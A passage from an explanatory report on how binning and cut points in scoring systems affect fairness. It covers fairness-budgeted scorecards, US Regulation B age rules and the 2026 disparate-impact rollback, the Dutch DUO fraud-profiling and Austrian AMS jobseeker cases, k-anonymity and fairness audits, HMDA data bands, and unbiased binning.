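Sudjianto (who also worked on LDA-XGB1) and Burakov avoid the problem with separate limits by limiting a single number, the group information value of the model's final scores. Their procedure looks for the scorecard that best separates repayers from defaulters while keeping that value within a "fairness budget". They test budgets from 0.1 to 3.0 and report that the first improvements in fairness reduce accuracy only a little, while very strict budgets reduce it a lot.

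The data are again synthetic: 20,000 borrowers, seven predictors, one protected attribute and a default rate of about 15%. With the same binning method, a logistic regression on one-hot bins had an AUC of 0.839, one on weights of evidence had 0.823, and boosted trees had 0.840. Sudjianto and Burakov conclude that good bins matter more than the encoding. The experiment supports only half of this conclusion, because it compares encodings but not good bins with bad ones.

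They also propose standard errors for information value, so that a lender can tell a real difference between groups from chance. This is sensible because a small group's share of a bin can be quite uncertain. In their example, a variable has a group information value of 0.066 with a standard error of 0.0069, and they put the probability that the true value exceeds the limit of 0.05 at 98.9%.

That figure overstates the certainty. Information value multiplies a difference in shares by a weight of evidence, and both are estimated from the same sample. The proposed formula accounts for the error in the weight of evidence but treats the difference in shares as exact. When the information value is small, the true standard error is about twice what the formula gives. In the example, it would be about 0.014, and the probability of a violation would fall to about 88%.

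The proposed test of whether a variable is related to the group has a more serious flaw. It assumes that the information value divided by its standard error is normally distributed when there is no relationship. In large samples, that quotient is the square root of the ordinary chi-square statistic, which grows with the number of bins. For an unrelated variable with six bins, the test would give a significant result more than half the time instead of 5% of the time. A lender could use the standard chi-square test instead.

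### How Regulation B treats age

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, covers age as well as race and sex. Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out how lenders must apply it. A lender may not consider race or sex in a credit decision. However, the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows age as a predictive variable in a credit scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", provided that the system does not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant (62 or older).

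Applicants aged 62 or older must therefore get at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group. Suppose a lender's overall repayment rate is 65% and 20 points again double the odds.

| Age bin | Repayment rate | Points from the data | Lawful points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | −12 | −12 |
| 30–44 | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| 45–61 | 75% | 14 | 14 |
| 62 and over | 70% | 7 | 14 or more |

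The lender could also comply by merging the top two bins or by giving ages 45 to 61 only 7 points, but it can't use the data as they are. The rule applies to any bin that includes people aged 62 or older, so a bin from 60 to 69 would need at least as many points as every younger bin. The same would be true of a top age quartile that began at 58. A cut point at 62 limits the adjustment to the people the rule protects.

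Younger adults get no such protection. The scorecard in the table deducts 12 points from everyone under 30, and Regulation B permits this if the scoring system is statistically sound. A lender may also favour older applicants more than the data support.

Some lenders use a different scorecard for each age range. If one card covers people in their twenties or younger and another covers everyone else, the CFPB does not treat the system as scoring age, because the second card spans a wide range that includes the elderly. If the lender puts older applicants on a narrower card, such as one for people over 55, the system does score age, and the lender must make sure that age does not count against the elderly as a class.

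The exception applies only to statistical scoring. A loan officer who decides case by case may not refuse someone for being 60, but may consider age when assessing other facts, such as whether the applicant's income will last until the loan is repaid.

Under separate rules for income, a lender may not discount or exclude income because it comes from a pension or a part-time job. But the lender may score total income, so a retiree whose pension falls in a low income bin can lawfully get few points for income. The age rule does not prevent this, even though low income bins may contain many retired people.

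### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

Under US law, a neutral rule has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group more than others. For nearly fifty years, Regulation B treated this as possible discrimination even when the lender had no intent to discriminate. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, reproduces the former wording, under which a practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by means with a less disparate impact.

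This test suits cut points well because a lender can usually compare many alternatives. At a cutoff of 0.66, the lender in the example could replace its three income bins with two equal-frequency bins. This would double group B's selection rate and add $14,000 in expected profit from the 350 extra loans, so the lender would have great difficulty defending the three bins.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of rules that include disparate-impact liability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). The CFPB published its final rule revising Regulation B on 22 April 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

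Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate-impact analysis. It still prohibits intentional discrimination, including the use of neutral criteria as proxies for a protected characteristic. The CFPB expects the change to lower compliance costs but had no data to estimate the savings, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB also acknowledged that some consumers may have weaker legal protection or find it harder to get credit.

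Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. The courts must now decide whether the CFPB has read the Act correctly. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington, DC, to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit on 29 October 2026. Until a court strikes down the rule, borrowers who bring disparate-impact claims under the Act must persuade a judge to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

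Mortgages are different, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on these claims, but repeal would not undo the Court's decision. The Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, family status and disability, but not age. A borrower could therefore use it to challenge a mortgage lender's income bins for their effect on Black applicants, but not on older ones.

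State law can go further. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. According to the complaint, as described in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), state officials have said that the rule covers minimum income requirements and automated decisions. The association also says that the rule requires a lender to prove that it had no less discriminatory way to reach its goal. No judge had ruled on these allegations when the suit was reported. Two weeks later, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

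These changes weaken the legal case for tools such as LDA-XGB1. Pangia and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the CFPB required lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Even then, that was a strong reading of the rules, which made the lack of an alternative part of a lender's defence but did not explicitly require a search. Federal credit rules now give lenders even less reason to search, although mortgage lenders and lenders in states such as New Jersey still have a reason to do so.

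Searching for fairer cut points may also carry a legal risk. The new Regulation B forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies when a lender designs them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected characteristics. A lender that uses race data to choose income cut points, in order to approve more Black applicants, might face a claim under that wording. The Mortgage Bankers Association similarly argues against New Jersey that the surest way to comply is to make race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. A lender would face less risk if it looked for cut points that predict repayment better and then checked their effect on each group. In the lending example, this approach would be enough to reject the three bins.

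### Age distinctions in the European Union

EU law has no age threshold like the American 62. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive prohibits discrimination in access to credit on the grounds listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include age, but lets lenders offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. It requires member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. The 2000 Employment Equality Directive similarly allows differences in treatment by age at work if they serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Under the credit directive's wording, a lender that took 12 points from everyone under 30 would have to justify doing so, just as it would for applicants over 62.

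## What happened in public agencies that scored people by age band?

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO used a scorecard to choose students for fraud checks. Students could get a grant for living away from their parents, and some claimed it while still living at home. DUO gave each student points for age, distance from the parents' home and type of education, and students with high scores were more likely to be checked. The Austrian employment service, AMS, used age groups to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work.

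### DUO's bands and weights

DUO calculated each student's score as follows:

risk score = education factor × (age-and-distance points + address-history points)

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the full rules. The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education (MBO 1–2), 1.1 for the higher vocational levels (MBO 3–4), 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The table gives the age-and-distance points.

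| Distance from parents | Age 15–18 | 19–20 | 21–22 | 23–24 | 25–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 120 | 110 | 105 | 100 | 80 |
| Up to 1 km | 100 | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 |
| 1–2 km | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 60 |
| 2–5 km | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 |
| 5–10 km | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| 10–20 km | 50 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 20–50 km | 35 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 50–500 km | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

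If DUO didn't know the distance, the student got no points from this table, and DUO usually put them in the category "unknown risk". The address-history points ranged from 0 to 30 and went mostly to students over 20 who had lived at the same address for several years. DUO classed scores of 80 or more as very high risk, 60–79 as high, 40–59 as medium, 20–39 as low and 1–19 as very low.

### How one student's score changed

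An 18-year-old in MBO 1–2 who lived 15 km from home scored 1.2 × 50 = 60, or high risk. On the student's 19th birthday, the score fell to 1.2 × 40 = 48, or medium risk, and stayed there until the student turned 21. At 21, the score fell to 36, or low risk, if the student had moved to a new address at the same distance at 19 or 20. If the student had stayed at the same address since 18, the score fell only to 42, still medium risk, because of five address-history points.

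A birthday could also raise a score. For example, a student in higher professional education who had lived at the same address, 3 km from home, since age 18 would score 70 (55 + 15) at 24 and 75 (45 + 30) at 25.

Distance usually affected the score more than age did. A 19-year-old in higher professional education scored 65 at 9.9 km from home and 40 at 10.1 km, a difference of 25 points. Only one step between neighbouring age bands in the table changed the score by more than 10 points.

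DUO staff chose students for home visits by hand, rather than by risk category alone. They worked through a list for each region, usually starting with the highest scores. Their instructions singled out students in the top three categories who, for example, lived near their parents or with a family with small children. A student who fell from high to medium therefore moved down the list, while one who fell from medium to low also left the group singled out in the instructions.

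### Did the bands match actual misuse?

DUO commissioned a review from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, whose *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing prejudice", 2024) traces the three variables to a pilot project and workshops in 2009 and 2010, where officials chose them from experience and "common sense". DUO then set the weights using data on 934 students, but left no record of how it had selected those students. If the sample included too many students from one group, that group could have received too many points. More checks on the group would then have uncovered more misuse, which would have made the weights seem correct.

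Random samples are better evidence, because neither the score nor DUO's staff influenced who was in them. DUO and government auditors drew one in 2014 and another in 2017.

| Age band | Points at 5–10 km | Misuse in 2014 sample | Misuse in 2017 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18 | 75 | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| 19–20 | 65 | 1 of 115 | 5 of 105 |
| 21–22 | 55 | 8 of 149 | 1 of 76 |
| 23–24 | 45 | 3 of 62 | 2 of 43 |
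| 25–50 | 35 | 2 of 37 | 1 of 45 |

In 2014, misuse was less common among students under 21 (0.7%) than among older students (5.2%), but DUO had assigned its points on the opposite assumption. In 2017, misuse was more common among the younger students (5.4% against 2.4%), but that sample included only vocational students. The two samples contain 25 cases of misuse in total, far too few to rank five age bands. Algorithm Audit concluded that the samples gave too little support for using either age or education.

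The evidence for distance was stronger, at least in 2014. Five of the 21 students living up to 1 km from their parents had misused the grant, compared with none of the 137 living more than 50 km away. The 2017 sample showed no significant differences by distance.

Algorithm Audit also found no good reason to use six risk categories instead of two. It saw some support in the 2014 sample for separating high and very high risk from the rest, but a cut point at 40 would have fitted that sample better than one at 60. DUO found misuse by 7 of the 49 students who scored 60 or more and 5 of the 38 in the medium category, but only 1 of the 231 with low or very low scores. Neither cut point would have worked in 2017, when misuse was slightly less common among students with high scores.

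### Whom DUO over-selected

A second report, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), used data from Statistics Netherlands on the origins of 248,650 students who received the grant in 2014. Students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe, made up 22% of recipients, 36% of those with high or very high scores, and 63% of those DUO selected for a check.

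The table compares their chances with those of students of Dutch origin.

| Outcome in 2014 | Chance relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| High or very high risk score | 2.0 times |
| Selection for a check | 6.2 times |
| Home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

The score explains only part of the over-selection. Even among students with high scores, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Staff could see names and addresses, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The instructions may also have contributed, because they excluded student houses from checks and directed staff towards students who lived near their parents, although the score already gave those students more points. Students who shared a postcode with their parents had 3.7 times the average score but 8.3 times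 the average chance of selection.

Students' level of education and distance from their parents created the gap in scores. In 2014, 63% of MBO 1–2 students had a non-European background, compared with 13% of university students. The share was over 40% among students living up to 1 km from their parents and 11% among those living more than 50 km away.

The age points, by contrast, reduced the gap between the groups on average, because students with a non-European background made up 43% of the 25–50 band, which received the fewest points. The reduction was too small to cancel the effects of education and distance. The effect of age among students close to the high-risk line is less clear. Holstege and colleagues found that students aged 15–18 who lived very near their parents also disproportionately had a non-European background, and these students received some of the highest scores.

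### What the bands themselves contributed

The two audits measure the effect of the score and its variables, but neither isolates the effect of the cut points. The bands clearly caused the sudden changes at a birthday or at 10 km, but they are less likely to explain the gap between groups. If DUO had used a smooth formula instead, vocational students and students living near home would still have received more points.

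The band for unknown distances is a partial exception. DUO often lacked the parents' address for students born outside Europe, including refugees, and so gave them a score of 0. In 2019, students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a high score, but Dutch-born children of non-European migrants were still over-represented in the high categories. An auditor who looked only at the 0.9 could have concluded that the scoring was fair. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

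An analyst could test some alternatives with the data from Statistics Netherlands, which show students' origins for every combination of education, age band and distance band. The analyst could merge bands or change the points assigned to them, then recount the high scores in each group, leaving out the address-history points. Testing a cut point at 12 km instead of 10 km would require DUO's individual records.

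### The official response

DUO stopped using the profile in 2023, after journalists reported that almost all the students lawyers were defending in these cases had a migration background. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, and DUO's director-general apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024. When the data on students' origins arrived that May, the minister wrote that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*. The government later announced €61 million in compensation. That decision affected more than 10,000 students, according to *DUO CUB*, a page about the audits, which also lists a Dutch court ruling of October 2024 that evidence from a discriminatory checking process is invalid.

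The Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had no objective justification for treating the groups of students differently. According to DataGuidance, the authority therefore held that DUO had processed their data unlawfully under the General Data Protection Regulation. This finding concerns the variables and weights, so better cut points alone would not have resolved it. Amnesty International argues in *Profiled without protection* (2024) that the profiling discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race.

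A Dutch state commission advised the government to stop data-driven profiling altogether and suggested checking people at random or checking everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Random checks would treat the groups more equally but would find far fewer cases per visit. In 2014, DUO found misuse in 1,238 of its 3,179 checks, or 39%, compared with 3.6% in the random sample. Finding as many cases at random would have taken about 34,000 checks. Staff also chose whom to visit, so the comparison doesn't show how much of DUO's success came from the score.

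### The Austrian jobseeker model

AMS instead set its weights by fitting a statistical model to data on earlier jobseekers. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) documents the method. The model sorts jobseekers into three classes by their predicted chances of finding work. *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) reports that AMS was planning in May 2022 to introduce these classes nationwide.

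One part of the model predicts whether a jobseeker will work for at least 90 days within seven months. Its inputs include sex, three age groups, education, nationality group and employment history. One version has 371 terms because it allows the effect of each input to depend on the others. Moving into an older age group can therefore change a woman's predicted chance of reaching 90 days by more or less than a man's, and the change can also vary with education or past employment.

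As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a birthday moves someone into the oldest age group, which lowers the log-odds of finding work by 0.5 for men and 0.7 for women, and that the lowest class covers everyone whose chance of finding work is below 27%.

| Jobseeker | Chance before the birthday | Chance after the birthday | Enters the lowest class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a fair chance | 40% | 29% | No |
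| Woman with a fair chance | 40% | 25% | Yes |
| Man with a very good chance | 90% | 85% | No |

The same birthday thus moves the woman into a lower class but neither of the men. AMS confirmed to its clients that a person's class could change when they entered a new age group, and added that the adviser's judgement always took priority over the computer's result. Slides from AMS (2020) describe the model as a "second opinion" but list exceptions to the adviser's control. For example, an AMS rule set the class for young people and anyone who already had a promise of a job.

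As at DUO, the bands determine the ages at which the prediction jumps, but they are not the only reason age matters. If older jobseekers in the data found work less often, a model that used age in years would probably also give them lower predictions. Those predictions could reflect discrimination by employers, which different cut points would not remove. AMS could measure the effect of the bands by refitting the model with age in years, with everything else unchanged, and counting how many people in each group change class.

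The effect on jobseekers also depends on how AMS uses the classes. A low prediction could help an older person if it leads to more training or support, but harm them if AMS reserves its most expensive courses for people with better chances.

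## What happens to fairness when ages and incomes are coarsened for privacy?

Organisations that share personal data often replace exact ages and incomes with ranges, so that outsiders can't work out which record belongs to whom. Removing names isn't enough, because ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of Americans, according to a finding cited in *Implications of Data Anonymization on the Statistical Evidence of Disparity* (Xu and Zhang, 2022). The people who set these bins aim to put enough records in each one, rather than to predict repayment or treat groups alike.

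### How k-anonymity works

Data publishers give each record the *k* − 1 matches that *k*-anonymity requires through generalisation, which replaces values with broader categories, and suppression, which deletes values or whole records. The table shows three ways to make the twelve applicants' ages 2-anonymous.

| Ages | Ten-year ranges | Twenty-year ranges for everyone | A wider range for the oldest | Deleting the oldest |
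|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, 25, 29 | 20–29 | 20–39 | 20–29 | 20–29 |
| 31, 34, 37 | 30–39 | 20–39 | 30–39 | 30–39 |
| 42, 48 | 40–49 | 40–59 | 40–49 | 40–49 |
| 53, 58 | 50–59 | 40–59 | 50–59 | 50–59 |
| 66 | 60–69 (alone) | 60–79 | 60–79 | no record |
| 79 | 70–79 (alone) | 60–79 | 60–79 | no record |

Twenty-year ranges put the two oldest applicants in a range with other applicants but make everyone else's ages less precise. The other solutions affect only the oldest two, either by giving them the widest range or by removing them from the data.

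*k-Anonymity in Practice* (Slijepčević, Henzl and colleagues, 2021) describes Mondrian, a popular algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at the median as long as each part keeps at least *k* records. With *k* = 3, it would divide these ages into the same quartiles as before.

Real records contain several identifying values, and each one makes two people's records less likely to match. If one of the two applicants in their forties is a woman and the other a man, publishing their sex makes each record unique again.

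Two stricter rules also protect sensitive values such as diagnoses. The first, ℓ-diversity, requires each set of matching records to contain at least ℓ different sensitive values, so that finding someone's set doesn't reveal their diagnosis. The second, *t*-closeness, requires the mix of sensitive values in each set to be within a distance *t* of the mix in the whole dataset.

### Unusual for their group

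A person can be typical of the whole population but unusual for their group. In the lending example, 300 of the 2,000 applicants earn $55,000, but only 50 of them belong to group B. Another 300 earn $5,000, and only 50 of those belong to group A. If the lender publishes each applicant's group and exact income with *k* = 100, it must delete B's 50 highest earners and A's 50 lowest earners.

This deletes only 5% of the records but exaggerates the difference between the groups. At an approval cutoff of 0.66, the lender using exact incomes approved 70% of group A and 30% of group B. In the published records, those rates become 700/950 = 74% and 250/950 = 26%, so the gap grows from 40 to 47 points even though no decision has changed. The gap in true positive rates grows from 38 to 45 points.

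The lender could avoid the deletions by merging the two lowest incomes into one bin and the two highest into another. Every combination of group and income bin would then contain at least 150 people, and a lender using these bins would make the same decisions as before. The three $20,000 bins also meet that minimum, but they halve group B's approvals at this cutoff. So the value of *k* alone doesn't determine how anonymisation affects approvals.

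### The Arcolezi audit

Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, measured the effect of anonymisation using three datasets. They trained gradient-boosted trees on the original data and on anonymised versions with *k* from 2 to 100. They let the anonymisation software delete up to 20% of records and ran each experiment 40 times. For Adult and ACSIncome, which contain US census data, the models predicted whether a person's income was above the median. For COMPAS, which covers 5,278 defendants in Florida, the models predicted whether a defendant's COMPAS risk score was above 3 out of 10.

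The largest changes they describe in figures are for men and women in Adult:

| Gap between men and women | Original data | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.2 | nearly 0.8 |
| Selection rate | 0.38 | almost 0.68 |

A true positive gap of 0.8 is extreme. It means the model correctly identifies at least 80% of one group's high earners and at most 20% of the other's. Arcolezi and colleagues call this measure the equalized odds difference, but their formula leaves out false positive rates.

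According to the paper's abstract, anonymisation can worsen group fairness by "up to four orders of magnitude", or ten-thousand-fold. The true positive gap here increases about four-fold. Since a gap can't exceed 1, it could grow ten-thousand-fold only if it started at 0.0001 or less, and the ratio would then be a poor measure of the harm.

When Arcolezi and colleagues compared racial groups in Adult, both gaps rose only slightly, and only at some values of *k*. On COMPAS and ACSIncome, at least two of their three group measures (these two gaps and the gap in accuracy) got worse for both race and gender. Results were similar when they used random forests or neural networks instead of boosted trees, and when they trained on as little as 10% of the data.

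The *t*-closeness results add less support than they seem to. The sensitive value in this audit is the outcome, and about half of the people in Adult have incomes above the median. The share of high earners in any set of matching records can therefore differ from the overall share by at most about 0.5. Of the three values of *t* in the audit, 0.55 adds no restriction to *k*-anonymity and 0.50 adds almost none. This probably explains why *t*-closeness and *k*-anonymity produced nearly the same gaps at *k* = 100.

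Arcolezi and colleagues say the gaps widened because generalisation and deletion distorted the data. Another possible cause is that their models could use race and gender as inputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem shows that wide bins make group membership more useful for prediction. If anonymisation removed most of the detail about age, education and work but left gender intact, a model would have to rely heavily on gender. Arcolezi and colleagues have published their code, so an analyst could check which inputs kept their detail at *k* = 100.

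### Why individual fairness seemed to improve

Individual fairness means that a model treats similar people similarly. Arcolezi and colleagues measured it partly by comparing the prediction for each person with those for the 100 people with the most similar records. The average difference fell almost to zero once *k* reached 10.

Binning produces this result almost automatically, because people with identical records get identical predictions. In the lending example with three $20,000 bins, the predicted chance of repaying stays the same at three of the five steps in income and jumps by 0.196 at the other two.

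| Difference in prediction between neighbouring incomes | Exact incomes | Three bins |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.100 | 0.078 |
| Largest | 0.100 | 0.196 |

The bins make the lender's treatment of similar people more consistent on average, but much less consistent when measured by the largest difference, since people earning $35,000 and $45,000 now get very different predictions. Arcolezi and colleagues saw a similar split, and their measure of the largest difference in prediction relative to the difference between records tended to worsen under *k*-anonymity for *k* from 2 to 50.

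According to the paper, the better averages come mainly from making records alike and may not reflect fairer treatment. A company could advertise the improvement while the gap between men and women quadrupled. The paper is also inconsistent about the improvement, reporting in one place that the average difference generally got worse on ACSIncome and in another that it improved on all three datasets. Its printed formula for consistency among neighbours counts matching predictions, yet the paper treats a lower value as better.

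### What the audit can't separate

Arcolezi and colleagues treated every input as identifying, including race and gender, which is a worst case for privacy. Their audit therefore doesn't show what would happen if a designer put only age and income into ranges. They also never tested income bins as a predictor, because income was the outcome in two datasets and absent from the third.

Their design also combines generalisation with deletion. They varied the permitted share of deleted records from 10% to 50% while keeping *k* at 10. Moderate deletion slightly narrowed the racial gaps in Adult, but on ACSIncome more deletion left the gaps unchanged or widened them. The experiment did not test ranges without deletion, which wasn't possible at high values of *k* because the software couldn't make the data anonymous with deletion limits of 15% or less.

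The models were also tested on generalised records, so a company that trains on anonymised data but has exact details for its own applicants might see different gaps. Slijepčević and colleagues note that *k* = 100 is far higher than the values people use in practice. They also found that the loss of accuracy depends strongly on the dataset and the anonymisation method, and that Mondrian preserved accuracy best of the four methods they compared. The effect on gaps between groups could depend on the method too.

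Two papers study related problems. *Learning from Anonymized and Incomplete Tabular Data* (2026) assesses ways to prepare anonymised records for machine learning by their predictive performance and privacy. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares methods for making models fairer, but it uses synthetic data protected by differential privacy, which relies on random noise instead of grouping values into ranges.

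### The choice of outcome threshold

The main results use the median income as the threshold between low and high earners. Arcolezi and colleagues also tried thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile, with *k* = 10. Anonymisation widened the gaps between groups across this range. The gaps were largest near the middle and smaller with thresholds below the 30th percentile or above the 70th, so the researchers advise against splitting an outcome at its median.

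This pattern is partly arithmetic. If two groups are the same size and a model predicts a high income for 10% of people, the groups' selection rates can differ by at most 20 points, with 20% in one group and none in the other. If the model predicts a high income for half of people, the rates can differ by up to 100 points. Moving the threshold towards either end therefore leaves less room for a gap, even if the model treats the groups no more fairly. This makes the purpose of the prediction a better basis for choosing the threshold than the size of the gap.

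### Auditing from anonymised records

Anonymisation can also mislead outsiders who look for discrimination in published data. Xu and Zhang used 486,924 hospital records from a large US state to check whether patients of different races and ethnicities were equally ill on admission, then repeated the analysis on anonymised versions of the records. With *k* = 2, Asian patients appeared to differ significantly from others in severity of illness, though the original data showed no such difference. Hispanic patients appeared significantly less ill under rules used by the Texas health department and significantly more ill with *k* = 5, but the original data supported neither finding.

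These errors came mainly from deleted values, not from ranges. The Texas rules, for example, remove a patient's race if fewer than ten patients at the hospital share it. Coarsening can also create false differences. Xu and Zhang prove that if a publisher replaces each person's outcome with the average for *k* similar people, the standard errors in a later analysis shrink by a factor of √*k*. At *k* = 4 they would be half their proper size, so chance differences would often look significant.

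Deletion matters most for skewed values such as income. The twelve incomes in the first example average about $59,700, but only $36,900 without the $310,000 earner. If that person belonged to the smaller of two groups, deleting their record could reverse the apparent difference in average income between the groups.

### Bands in public mortgage data

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires many US lenders to report details of each mortgage application, partly so that the public can look for discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019) describes how the bureau coarsens these records before publishing them, starting with 2018 data.

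| Reported value | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Age | Under 25; 25–34; 35–44; 45–54; 55–64; 65–74; over 74; and whether the person is 62 or older |
| Monthly debts as a share of income | Under 20%; 20% to under 30%; 30% to under 36%; exact values from 36% to under 50%; 50% to under 60%; 60% or more |
| Loan amount and property value | The midpoint of a $10,000 interval |
| Credit score | Nothing |

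The CFPB's list of values to coarsen includes applicants' debt-to-income ratios but not their incomes. The bands for these ratios show how a publisher can protect privacy and still keep detail where decisions change. The CFPB first proposed a band from 30% to 40%, but many lenders use 36% as a benchmark, and consumer groups asked for more detail around it. The final version gives exact values from 36% to 50%, a range that contains several other benchmarks.

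Outside that range, the bands can make a lender that applies one rule to everyone appear to discriminate, or they can hide real discrimination from an auditor. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose debts are below 55% of income, and 100 people from each of two groups fall in the band from 50% to 60%. If 70 people in group A and 40 in group B are below 55%, the public data show approval rates of 70% and 40% for applicants in the same band, although the lender applied the same limit to both groups. If the lender instead accepts group A up to 55% but group B only up to 52%, and 60 people in each group are below their own limit, both approval rates are 60% and the auditor cannot see the discrimination in the public data.

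The marker for age 62 lets an auditor compare applicants whom Regulation B protects as elderly with younger ones. It also identifies people aged 62 to 64, who have just become eligible for many reverse mortgages, which let older owners borrow against their homes. Analysts still use the data to follow that market, as in HousingWire's *Analysis shows proprietary reverse mortgages grew 118% in 2025* (2026). The age bands are less helpful for younger applicants. If a scorecard deducted points from everyone under 30, an auditor would have difficulty detecting it because the 25–34 band includes people on both sides of 30.

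Consumer groups also asked the CFPB to extend the age bands to 84, so that auditors could see how lenders treat the oldest borrowers. The bureau refused because applicants over 84 would probably be few and therefore easier to identify. The rarest applicants are therefore grouped into the widest band, as was the 79-year-old among the twelve applicants.

The $10,000 intervals for loan amounts have the opposite weakness, since they are coarsest for small loans relative to the amount borrowed. A loan of $20,000 appears as $25,000, an error of 25%, while a loan of $400,000 appears as $405,000, an error of about 1%. The CFPB considered intervals that widen with the size of the loan but rejected them, partly because they would make the data less useful in expensive regions.

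The missing credit scores probably limit a fairness audit more than any of the bands do. If a lender refuses one group more often, an outsider can't tell whether the refused applicants had worse scores. Consumer groups suggested publishing each score as a percentile range, a form of quantile binning. The CFPB decided that even a range would reveal too much about anyone whose record an outsider identified.

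## Can cut points be chosen so that every bin has the same mix of groups?

Asudeh and colleagues propose that anyone who bins a variable before sharing a dataset should give every bin the same mix of groups as the whole dataset, which they call unbiased binning. If women make up 30% of the records, they should make up 30% of each bin. Asudeh and colleagues worry that ordinary income bins concentrate a poorer group in the lowest bins, and that this imbalance can affect the decisions of any model trained on them.

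They measure the problem by bin bias, which is the largest difference, over all bins and groups, between a group's share of a bin and its share of the whole dataset. In the lending example, group B makes up 50% of applicants but 77% of the bottom $20,000 bin and 23% of the top one, so the bin bias is 27 percentage points. The middle bin has the same mix as the whole dataset, yet refusing it at a cutoff of 0.66 halved group B's approvals. One group can therefore lose a larger share of its loans even when the refused bin is perfectly mixed.

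A single bin containing everyone always has the right mix, so the designer has to fix the number of bins in advance. Asudeh and colleagues then look for the unbiased solution with that many bins that is closest to quantile bins, meaning the one whose largest and smallest bins differ least in size.

### Where the cut points can go

The table lists the 16 people of Asudeh and colleagues' toy example from the lowest income to the highest.

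| Position | Group | Blue so far | Position | Group | Blue so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 0 | 9 | red | 4 |
| 2 | red | 0 | 10 | red | 4 |
| 3 | blue | 1 | 11 | blue | 5 |
| 4 | red | 1 | 12 | blue | 6 |
| 5 | blue | 2 | 13 | blue | 7 |
| 6 | blue | 3 | 14 | red | 7 |
| 7 | red | 3 | 15 | red | 7 |
| 8 | blue | 4 | 16 | blue | 8 |

Half of all the people are blue. Counting from the bottom, exactly half are also blue among the first 6, 8, 12, 14 or 16 people. Asudeh and colleagues call these positions boundary candidates and prove that an unbiased binning can have cut points only at these positions.

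Let *r* be the blue share of the whole dataset and *b*(*i*) the number of blue people among the lowest *i* people. Position *i* is a candidate if *b*(*i*) = *r* × *i*. The lowest bin of an unbiased binning must have a blue share of *r*, so it must end at a candidate. If that bin ends at *i* and the next ends at *j*, the next bin must contain *r* × (*j* − *i*) blue people. This brings the total to *r* × *j*, so *j* is also a candidate. The same step applies to every later bin. Conversely, the people between any two candidates *i* and *j* have a blue share of *r*, because *b*(*j*) − *b*(*i*) = *r* × (*j* − *i*).

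A cut point anywhere else can unbalance the next bin as well. Only one of the first four people is blue. If one bin ends at position 4 and the next ends at position 8, where the running share of blue is back to half, three of the four people in that next bin must be blue.

There are 455 ways to divide 16 people into four bins, but the theorem leaves only four to check.

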